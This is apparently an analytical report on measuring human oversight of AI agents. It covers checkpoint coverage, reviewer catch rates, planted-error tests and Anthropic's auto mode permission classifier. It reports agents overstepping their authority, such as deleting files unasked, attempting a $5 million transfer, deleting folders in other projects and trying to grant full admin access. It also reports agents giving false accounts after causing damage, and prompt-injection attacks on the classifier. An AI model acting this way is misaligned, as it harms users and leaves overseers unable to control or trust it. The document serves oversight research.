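Reach depends on what the agent is connected to. A command that is harmless on a test copy is serious on the live customer database, and Zhu and Cai point out that a short API call may affect a live bank or hospital. But an action that stays inside the workspace can still be unsafe. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents hold back when they should, Gemini 3 Flash was told to delete everything in the workspace's documents folder. It did so without asking for confirmation, and the deleted files included an archive it had just made there.

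Privilege matters because a change to access rights affects what can happen later. An administrator can withdraw a permission in seconds but can't undo what someone has already done with it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. It places changes to permissions and the creation of sub-agents at the top because they amplify what an agent can do. Wire transfers and regulatory filings rank lower.

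The size of the possible harm needs to be assessed apart from reversibility, since an action can change nothing and still do harm. Hsu and colleagues put reading data in their lowest class but record the data's sensitivity separately because it can raise the risk considerably. A list based only on reversibility would leave out operations such as an agent opening thousands of medical records.

### Four ways to tag operations

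The simplest way to tag operations is with a fixed list of tools. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code works this way, running read-only tools by itself and asking before it uses any other. A fixed list is predictable, but it usually doesn't account for what a particular call does.

Tool makers' own descriptions are an unreliable basis for such a list. For example, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five classes for 481 tools and compared the results with their own labels. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. Twenty tools would need approval under the labels but not under the hints, and 41 would need it under the hints but not under the labels. The labels are only drafts,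 so these disagreements can't be read as error rates. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the labels with suggestions from an AI, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were higher.

Policy labels on data and tools capture more of the context. In the design that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* builds on, labels combine when the agent mixes data. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If untrusted text could have influenced the agent's decision to send that summary, the agent can email it to Ben freely but needs approval to email it to Ana. These labels work well for identifying calls an attacker might have caused. They are less useful for identifying consequential calls, because an agent working only from trusted instructions could delete the wrong customer table without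 breaking the policy.

A model can also score each action for severity, which helps with actions that nobody listed in advance. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lets its classifier open files before deciding, because whether a script is safe to run can depend on its contents. Somebody still has to choose the score at which an action is tagged as consequential. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude rated groups of similar tool calls for risk from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6 and trading cryptocurrency autonomously 2.2. A cut-off of 4 would include the medical records but leave out the deployments and the trades.

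Model raters also disagree. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three AI personas label 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The cautious persona labeled 80 of the actions unsafe to run without a person, and the pragmatic one only 38. Using the cautious persona's labels instead of the pragmatic one's would more than double the denominator of coverage.

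Finally, the company that deploys the agent can set tiers itself. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three: low-risk, reversible actions run without review, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would also send a person any action that is novel or in which the system has low confidence. Tiers can reflect what matters to a particular business, but they also let the company set the standard by which its own oversight is judged.

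In Set-up B, if the company counted only the eight gated operations and the merge as consequential, coverage would be nine out of nine, or 100%, and the calculation would leave out the three unseen operations in the migration script. The list used to measure coverage should therefore be separate from the list that triggers approvals.

The migration script is a useful test of all four methods.

| Method | What happens with the migration script | Main weakness |
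|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool list | Tagged only if the list includes every script | Ignores what the call does |
| Policy labels | Needs approval only if untrusted data could have influenced the call | Doesn't address the agent's own mistakes |
| Model's severity score | Tagged if the model reads the script and recognises the danger | Depends on the model and the cut-off |
| Deployer's tiers | Not tagged, because nothing in the call matches the list | The company can leave out its own gaps |

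A company can combine a fixed list for familiar tools with a model for scripts. Waghmare and Sufi add a cautious default that treats a tool as irreversible if it has neither a label nor a trusted hint.

### Operations per checkpoint and coverage

Two measures use the same 12 operations and are easy to confuse:

consequential operations per checkpoint = consequential operations ÷ human checkpoints

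coverage = consequential operations a person saw in time ÷ all consequential operations

A low value of the first measure appears to mean close oversight, because there are many checkpoints for each dangerous step. Set-up A does better than Set-up B on this measure but worse on coverage.

| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential operations per checkpoint | 12 ÷ 26 = 0.46 | 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 |
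| Checkpoints that cover a consequential operation | 3 of 26, or 12% | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Coverage | 3 ÷ 12 = 25% | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% |

The ranking reverses because most of A's checkpoints fall on harmless actions. Of its 24 permission prompts, 22 are for routine commands. The first measure divides one total by another, so it doesn't reflect whether the checkpoints fall on the dangerous operations. If Set-up A also prompted for permission before 26 file reads, operations per checkpoint would halve to 0.23, but coverage would stay at 25%.

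When each relevant checkpoint covers one operation, as here, the three rows are connected:

coverage = share of checkpoints that cover a consequential operation ÷ consequential operations per checkpoint

For Set-up B, this gives 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 75%. A company can therefore raise coverage without adding checkpoints, by moving them from harmless actions to consequential ones.

One checkpoint can also cover several operations. If B had a gate that showed the developer the contents of the migration script, coverage would rise from 75% to 100% with only 11 checkpoints. A gate that showed only the script's name would not raise coverage.

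Operations that a person refuses should count in both the numerator and the denominator of coverage. If the developer in Set-up B refused one operation and the analyst dropped it because it never ran, coverage would fall from 9 out of 12 (75%) to 8 out of 11 (73%), even though the gate had worked as intended. Repeated attempts at the same refused operation should count once.

Notifying a person after an operation has run doesn't count towards coverage. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes a related legal argument about irreversible actions such as emails to third parties, payments, changes to production databases and deployments to live systems. It argues that where such actions would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, a person must be able to intervene in real time, not only review them afterwards.

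### Weighting operations by severity

Plain coverage gives a code merge the same importance as the deletion of customer records. An analyst can correct this by giving each operation a weight for the harm it could do:

severity-weighted coverage = total weight of operations seen in time ÷ total weight of all consequential operations

Suppose the company in the billing example uses weights of 1, 5 and 25. The three operations in the migration script rewrite or delete live customer records, so they get 25 each. Four others, including the change to a live database table and the deployment of the payment service, get 5 each. The remaining five, including the merge, get 1 each.

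| Weight per operation | Operations | Seen in Set-up A | Seen in Set-up B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total weight | 100 | 7 | 25 |

Severity-weighted coverage is 7% in A and 25% in B. B still does better, but its score is down from 75% under plain coverage because the three operations nobody saw account for three-quarters of the weight.

The result depends heavily on the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 instead, weighted coverage would be 16% in A and 52% in B. There is no standard scale. Turan assigns a penalty of 5 for letting through an action that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked, and acknowledges that the second figure is a choice. A model's risk scores can't simply be used as weights, because Anthropic treats its 1-to-10 scores as comparisons, so a 6 isn't necessarily three times as bad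 as a 2. A company should set its weights before the run and publish unweighted coverage alongside the weighted figure.

### Anthropic's study of API tool calls

In Anthropic's study, Claude classified 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of all the calls, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval.

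Coverage cannot be inferred from the 73%. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) were irreversible, and about 270,000 (27%) had no apparent human in the loop. Those 270,000 could include all of the irreversible calls or none of them, so the percentages are compatible with any coverage from 0% to 100%. Having a human in the loop "in some way" is also a much weaker condition than seeing a particular operation in time to stop it.

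Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, but complex tasks aren't necessarily consequential. An agent could write a compiler without doing anything irreversible, while a one-line edit to a live pricing rule could overcharge thousands of customers. The drop is a reason to check coverage on complex tasks, but it doesn't show that coverage is lower there.

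Claude's classifications are another source of uncertainty. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Even rare errors could distort the 0.8%. If Claude mislabelled 0.4% of reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the calls behind that figure would be mistakes. Irreversible calls that Claude missed would make the figure too low.

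The sample also mixes real work with evaluations. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades took place, and believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests. Without session data, the study can't show how many jobs included an irreversible action, or whether several harmless-looking calls together produced one.

Sampling individual calls gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sample and often involves long series of file edits, which are usually easy to undo. The share of jobs with at least one irreversible action could therefore be far higher than 0.8%. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible, a run of 400 calls, the length of the billing job, would contain about three irreversible actions.

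### Why random review misses rare operations

Suppose a person reviews a random 5% of the actions in such a run, or about 20 of the 400. Each of the three irreversible actions has a 95% chance of escaping review. The chance that all three escape is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or 86%

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the three, the person would have to review 63% of all actions, or 98% to have the same chance of seeing all three. If the company could identify the three actions beforehand, it could put a gate at each one, and the person would see all three in three reviews.

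Rarity also makes coverage hard to measure in short sessions. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and they occur independently, 73% of sessions with 40 calls contain none. Coverage of irreversible actions is undefined for those sessions because it would be zero divided by zero. Analysts should pool the operations from many sessions and report how many there were.

A small sample is weak evidence of high coverage, even if a person reviewed every operation in it. If true coverage were 95%, there would still be an 86% chance that a person had reviewed all the operations in a random sample of three. To rule out coverage of 95% or less with the usual 5% risk of error, an analyst needs a random sample of 59 operations, all of which a person reviewed.

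### Consequences that depend on context

The consequences of an action can depend on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A single tag for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in some of these cases, whichever class the company chose.

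A log that tags operations by their outcome also misses consequential operations that happen to fail. In one *AgentAbstain* case, an agent ordered a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account didn't have enough money. It is better to follow Waghmare and Sufi's rule and classify each call by what it would do if it succeeded as requested.

Sometimes an operation is found to be consequential only after the run. For example, a change to a settings file may look routine at the time, but a month later the company may discover that it exposed customer data. The analyst can then add the operation to the list, but should keep the original coverage figure next to the revised one. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the figure changed because supervision changed or because the company learned more about what the operations did.

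### Harmless steps that add up

Coverage counts operations one at a time, so it can miss harm that arises from a combination of them. Hsu and colleagues give the example of three agents that share the work of making a payment: one retrieves the data, another prepares the transaction and a third submits it. Because no single agent carries out the whole action, the company has to tag operations across the whole group, and a person who approves the submission needs to see where the data came from.

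Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any call that could send data out as irreversible if the agent has read data earlier in the session, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have produced 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

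That is a large gain for nine extra requests, but all 11 additional cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18. The replay also used only one model, and nobody answered the requests.

*POLAR* (2026) accounts for accumulation by searching for actions that could reverse what an agent has done and calculating a cumulative loss for the whole sequence. An analyst could similarly tag a sequence as one consequential operation once its cumulative loss passes a limit.

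### Operations that the tags miss

Missed tags make coverage look too high. Suppose tagging misses a fifth of all consequential operations and a person reviews none of those. The 12 tagged operations in the billing example would then be only 80% of the true total of 15. Set-up B's coverage would be 9 out of 15, or 60%, instead of 75%, and Set-up A's would be 3 out of 15, or 20%, instead of 25%. In both cases, true coverage is 0.8 times the measured figure. If people happen to review some of the missed operations, the general formula is:

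true coverage = (1 − m) × c + m × r

Here m is the share of consequential operations that tagging misses, c is the measured coverage, and r is the share of the missed operations that a person reviewed anyway. Usually r will be low, because the same tags often determine where the gates go.

A miss rate of one in five is plausible. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code's Auto mode classifier misses 17% of the actions it should stop, and reports a significantly higher rate in its own test on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

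Over-tagging can also inflate coverage. If three of the nine operations that a person reviewed in Set-up B were harmless, true coverage would be six out of nine, or 67%.

Random review is poor at stopping rare operations but useful for estimating how many the tags miss. Suppose a month's log contains 400 tagged operations and 40,000 untagged calls. An analyst checks 500 of the untagged calls and finds one consequential operation. That rate suggests 80 missed operations, or 17% of an estimated total of 480. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single find. The 95% confidence interval runs from about two missed operations to about 440, so the tags could be missing fewer than 1% of consequential operations or more than half. The analyst can narrow that range by checking more calls, starting with scripts and other calls that can contain several operations.

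## Testing whether people catch errors at checkpoints

Coverage shows how many consequential operations a person could have stopped, but not whether the person would have stopped a bad one. The catch rate measures that:

catch rate = bad actions the reviewer stops ÷ bad actions shown to the reviewer

An analyst can't use an ordinary log to measure how often reviewers catch errors, because nobody has marked which actions were bad. The analyst can instead look in the log for indirect signs of attention, or plant a known error and see what the reviewer does.

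### Signs of attention in the approval log

In their working draft on agents in financial services, Hsu and colleagues use the quality of human approvals to help determine an agent's autonomy tier. An agent is in tier T2 if a person approves every material action and the log shows that the approvals are substantive. If people approve requests by reflex, the agent moves to T3, where the person is only a fallback, even if the software still requires approval for everything. The draft suggests checking four signs, each of which has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

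| Sign | Worrying pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Most answers come within a second or two | The reviewer recognises a routine command |
| Edit rate | Nobody ever changes a proposal | The proposals are good, or the prompt only offers yes and no |
| Rejection rate | Close to zero | Few of the actions are bad |
| Named resource | The prompt doesn't show which database or account the action affects | The reviewer knows it from elsewhere |

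People who spend longer on each approval don't necessarily catch more errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who approved every action themselves spent about 8 seconds on each and stopped 59.6% of the overreach. Another 44 people saw only ten actions, because a model had allowed the other eight. They spent about 12 seconds on each and stopped 53.9%, though their prompts were probably harder on average, since the model had removed routine ones.

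The approval rate is the easiest sign to calculate and the easiest to misread. It depends on three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of prompts that show a bad action, c is the catch rate, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses. The log gives only the left-hand side of the equation. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. Someone who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the bad actions, a catch rate of 3%.

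The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way, although Anthropic reads it as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in an earlier engineering post. The refusal rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%, possibly because users became less careful, newer models proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures cover different users.

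Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That seems likely, but a developer may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another software library or want a smaller change. The 39% therefore can't be used as the rate at which users catch errors in plans, and the comparison doesn't show that reviewing plans is 13 times as effective as reviewing commands.

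Recording the reason for each rejection would help. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permission requests. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person may be tired of answering.

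### Planting a known error

A direct test shows the reviewer an action that the tester knows to be bad. Hsu and colleagues suggest doing this periodically with incorrect but harmless proposals, which the system intercepts before they take effect. A company could run the test in five steps:

1. Write the bad actions in advance, drawing on the list of consequential operations, and decide what counts as a catch.
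2. Replace a real prompt with a planted one at a random point in the work, in the usual format.
3. Make sure the planted action can't run. Whatever the reviewer answers, the harness discards it and then shows the real prompt.
4. Record the answer, the time it took and how many prompts the reviewer had already answered.
5. Tell the reviewer afterwards, and leave the planted prompt out of the checkpoint count.

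In Set-up B, the gate before the customer email could show a request to email all 5,000 customers when the plan mentioned a pilot group of 50. The reviewer has to be able to see the error at the gate. If the gate showed only the name of a mailing script, a miss would be due to the poor display rather than the developer's carelessness.

Planted errors should also be rare. A reviewer who expects one in every five prompts will read more carefully than usual, and the test will overestimate the normal catch rate. But the rarer they are, the longer the test takes. If reviewers stop 10 of 20 planted actions, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 27% to 73%. If they stop 50 of 100, it runs from 40% to 60%. Most companies would have to pool results across a team to get 100 planted errors.

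Studies should report a false-alarm rate with the catch rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every error. In Yan's study, people who personally reviewed each action refused 5.9% of the actions the task required.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic published a planted-error test in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command caused no damage. Anthropic also tested the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

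The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But the testers may not have behaved like developers at work. They worked in a test environment with no code or customers of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful. Knowing that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, may have had the opposite effect. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study reported that their scrutiny depends on the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, time pressure and their trust in the agent.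 A developer guarding a live customer database would therefore probably do better than 13.6%, but the test can't show how much better.

The choice of command could bias the result in the opposite direction. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, and reviewers would presumably miss more of the subtle ones, such as a correct-looking migration aimed at the wrong server.

The catch rate also fell as sessions went on. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who saw it late may have included more people who click through prompts quickly and would have missed it at any point. Planting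 several errors per person, at random positions, would separate the two explanations.

Anthropic was also defending a product change, and it had made the central claim before it released the data. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic telling a conference audience that auto mode was far safer than "the average human reviewer" for the main risks. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which gives some protection against bias, but an independent replication on developers' own projects would be stronger evidence than a larger sample of the same kind.

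### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model rated how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

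These are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, manual mode would have 63 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 and auto mode would have 72, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

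The people in the two groups may also have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who follow that advice will use manual mode for riskier jobs, and more of those jobs can damage production, however well the user reviews them.

The figures also don't give a catch rate, because they leave out the bad actions that people refused. In addition, a session with manual approval can include calls that an allow-rule let through without anyone seeing them. The comparison is useful evidence that manual approval doesn't prevent serious harm in practice, but weak evidence that auto mode would have prevented it.

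### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Yan's reviewers stopped 59.6% of overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test. Three differences between the studies could explain this. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved, instead of shell commands. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so refusing was a normal part of the task. Participants also answered questions about similar actions beforehand, which may have made them more alert.

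The catch rate also varied widely within the study. Among the people who approved every action, only 12% refused to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. For most of the other five actions, such as reading bank transactions, about 65% refused. Many people would gladly let an assistant confirm their flight, so the 12% may reflect a disagreement with the researcher about what counts as an error. A company that planted only one type of error could make its catch rate high or low by choosing which type to plant.

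A third group of 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the overreach actions appeared as prompts, they approved 133 of 199. People had explicitly approved 90% of the overreach that went ahead in this group. Yan can't tell why this group approved more, and assigned some of its members separately from the original random draw. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so asking reviewers how much control they feel can't replace testing whether they catch errors.

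Developers' accounts also suggest that many prompts go unread. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before testing a new permission tool. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. With so few people, the true share of careful readers could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. Self-reports can also differ from actual behaviour. The new tool replaced "Always Allow" with permission for a limited set of files or recipients, and participants chose lasting permissions 3.5 times as often. That would reduce the number of checkpoints, but the agent would still have to ask again when it went beyond the limits.

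Some errors get through because nobody could have recognised them from the prompt. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Human review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned approvals off or accepted everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action, for example because it named a script without showing the contents. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

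More attention wouldn't have helped with most of those 31 prompts, but it might have helped in the 80 cases if users had been looking at all. The counts can't give a catch rate because people rarely publicly report bad commands they refused. The counts also include 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

A person who signs off a milestone after reading only the agent's summary could miss damage that a list of changed files would reveal. Where the reports described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lists the changed files and holds the changes back until the user accepts them.

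### Whether a classifier can replace the reviewer

The main argument for automated review is that repetition doesn't make a classifier less accurate. In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and it can check every call that reaches it without making the work wait for a person. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

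Another outside test provides little evidence about how well the classifier works, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, or about one in 1,100.

The classifier does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* stress-tests it with AmPermBench, a set of 128 scenarios that deliberately leave it unclear how much the user has authorised. The scenarios produced 253 actions that changed something. The system let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to two summaries of the paper, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Both link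 the misses to file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Anthropic explains that version control makes such edits easy to review later, but an edit to a deployment file can still change a live system once someone applies it. The current rate may be lower, because the paper dates from April 2026 and Anthropic reported improvements in August.

Li and colleagues found an even larger gap when they replayed 50 real coding sessions. They counted 291 times that an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, such as by deleting a folder in a different project. Auto mode stopped six of them. They stress that this isn't a defect, because auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has agreed to. Their own tool, which does track the user's authorisations, caught 278 of the 291.

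| Test of auto mode | Actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Not published | 7% |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, unclear authorisation | 253, including harmless ones | 81% |
| Li and colleagues, actions beyond earlier consent | 291 | 98% |

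The miss rate ranges from 6% to 98% because the tests define a bad action differently and the classifier changed between some of them. The 89% catch rate from the August test therefore applies to obvious dangers, not to automated review in general. The 17% miss rate comes from real mistakes Claude made in Anthropic employees' sessions, so it is more realistic than the results of the artificial tests. With only 52 cases, however, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

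Wang and colleagues argue that no classifier can make human participation unnecessary. Users' requests are imprecise, and some of the information needed to judge an action is only in the user's head. A model has to infer the user's intent, whereas a rule or approval from the user expresses it directly. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a model that guards it. None of the 21 commercial systems that Wang and colleagues examined relied on a model alone to decide whether an action matched the user's intent.

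The point about missing information is the most convincing, and Anthropic's analysis supports it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history, but the person who wrote it knows what they meant. A classifier can do well when the request is explicit. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to grant full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

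The other reasons are weaker. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool output from the classifier to make manipulation harder, although this can't rule out every attack. The survey of commercial systems dates from April 2026, and Claude Code's default mode has since started using a model to judge the user's intent. Wang, Li and Tian also worked on *Options, Not Clicks*, so neither paper independently supports the other.

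Wang and colleagues criticize approval prompts for turning users into "OK-button machines", and they also count setting rules and boundaries as participation. Their argument is therefore compatible with letting a classifier handle routine calls while a person decides the few cases that depend on their intentions. Anthropic takes a similar position, conceding that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully and that it shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

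Anthropic's test used obviously dangerous actions and reviewers with no stake in the project, and both choices favoured the classifier. The evidence lacks a comparison of people with the classifier on ambiguous actions, using reviewers who set the task themselves.

### Expected catches

Coverage and catch rate together determine how many bad actions a set of checkpoints is likely to stop:

expected catches = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_R

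R is the number of bad actions a person reviews, and each c is the chance that the reviewer stops that action. Bad actions that nobody reviews add nothing. Suppose all 12 consequential operations in the billing example were bad and every review had the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad operations reviewed | 3 | 9 |
| Expected catches | 3 × 0.136 = 0.41 | 9 × 0.136 = 1.22 |
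| Bad operations that go ahead | 11.59 | 10.78 |

B stops three times as many bad operations as A with fewer than half the checkpoints, but on average almost 11 of the 12 still go ahead with B. Its 75% coverage makes it look much safer than it is. If reviewers caught 60% of the bad operations they reviewed, close to the rate in Yan's study, A would stop an average of 1.8 and B 5.4.

Using one catch rate for all reviews is a simplification. The developer spends 25 minutes on the final diff and may well catch a bad merge more often than a bad command in a prompt. If the catch rate were 60% for the merge and 13.6% for everything else, expected catches would be 0.87 in A and 1.69 in B. A company that runs planted-error tests should therefore estimate a separate rate for each type of checkpoint.

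### How extra prompts can reduce catches

Adding checkpoints can lower the total if the extra ones make people less attentive at the checkpoints that matter. Suppose the company in Set-up B adds 60 routine prompts before the first gate, and the catch rate then falls from 17% to 5%, the early and late rates in Anthropic's test.

| Version of Set-up B | Checkpoints | Bad operations reviewed | Catch rate | Expected catches |
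|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 10 | 9 | 17% | 1.53 |
| 60 extra prompts for harmless calls | 70 | 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 60 extra prompts, one showing the migration script | 70 | 12 | 5% | 0.60 |

Checkpoint density rises sevenfold, but expected catches fall by about 70%. Even when one of the new prompts brings coverage to 100%, the developer stops fewer bad operations than before. At a catch rate of 5%, the developer would have to review 3.4 times as many bad operations to stop the same number as before.

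This calculation assumes that the extra prompts cause the whole drop, which Anthropic's comparison between different testers can't establish. Yan's results also suggest caution, because people who answered ten prompts stopped no more overreach than those who answered 18, though 18 may be too few for fatigue to show. A company can plant errors at different points in long sessions to find out where its own reviewers start to tire.

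### Why repeated reviews don't multiply protection

It is tempting to assume that a second review catches the same share of errors as the first. If ten reviews of one bad action were independent and each had a 13.6% chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.864¹⁰ = 0.77, or 77%

But if a developer doesn't know that a command is dangerous, showing it to them ten times won't help, and the chance of catching it stays close to 13.6%. Someone who has approved a flawed plan may also be less likely to question the command that carries it out, because it looks like what they agreed to.

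Reviews of different actions can depend on each other too. This dependence leaves the expected total for Set-up B at 1.22 but changes the risk. If the nine reviews are independent, the developer has a 73% chance of stopping at least one bad operation. If instead 13.6% of developers read everything and the rest read nothing, there is a 13.6% chance of stopping all nine and an 86.4% chance of stopping none. A company can tell these cases apart only by planting more than one error per reviewer and checking whether the same people keep missing them.

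A second reviewer of a different kind may also add less than expected. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers would have stopped about 16 of them if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they stopped only six. This raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

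## Reporting the results and setting requirements

The table collects the results for both set-ups of the billing example. The last row assumes that all 12 consequential operations are bad and that the developer stops 13.6% of the bad actions they review, as the testers did in Anthropic's planted-command study.

| Measure | Set-up A | Set-up B | Which looks better supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per checkpoint | 15.4 | 40 | A |
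| Mean gap | 8.0 minutes | 22.2 minutes | A |
| Time-weighted gap | 43.0 minutes | 22.2 minutes | B |
| Longest gap | 90 minutes | 22.2 minutes | B |
| Consequential operations per checkpoint | 0.46 | 1.2 | A |
| Coverage | 25% | 75% | B |
| Expected catches, out of 12 | 0.41 | 1.22 | B |

The three measures that favour A all divide a total by the number of checkpoints or gaps, so A's 22 prompts for routine commands improve all three. Without those prompts, A would have four checkpoints, 100 actions per checkpoint and a mean gap of 67 minutes. Its coverage would still be 25%, and at the same catch rate its expected catches would still be 0.41.

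### How three readers would use the table

A developer who wants fewer interruptions would prefer B, which has 10 checkpoints to A's 26. Dropping A's 22 routine prompts would save the developer about 11 minutes, at 30 seconds per prompt, and avoid most of the task switching. Coverage wouldn't suffer, but the developer would be slower to notice an agent pursuing the wrong approach. One or two milestone reviews would guard against that with far fewer interruptions.

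A deployer accountable for harm should start with the last two rows. A gate that shows the contents of the migration script would bring B's coverage to 100%, but expected catches would rise only from 1.22 to 1.63. More than ten of the 12 bad operations would still go ahead. After adding that gate, the deployer would gain more from clearer prompts, a classifier as a second check, or backups that make the operations reversible.

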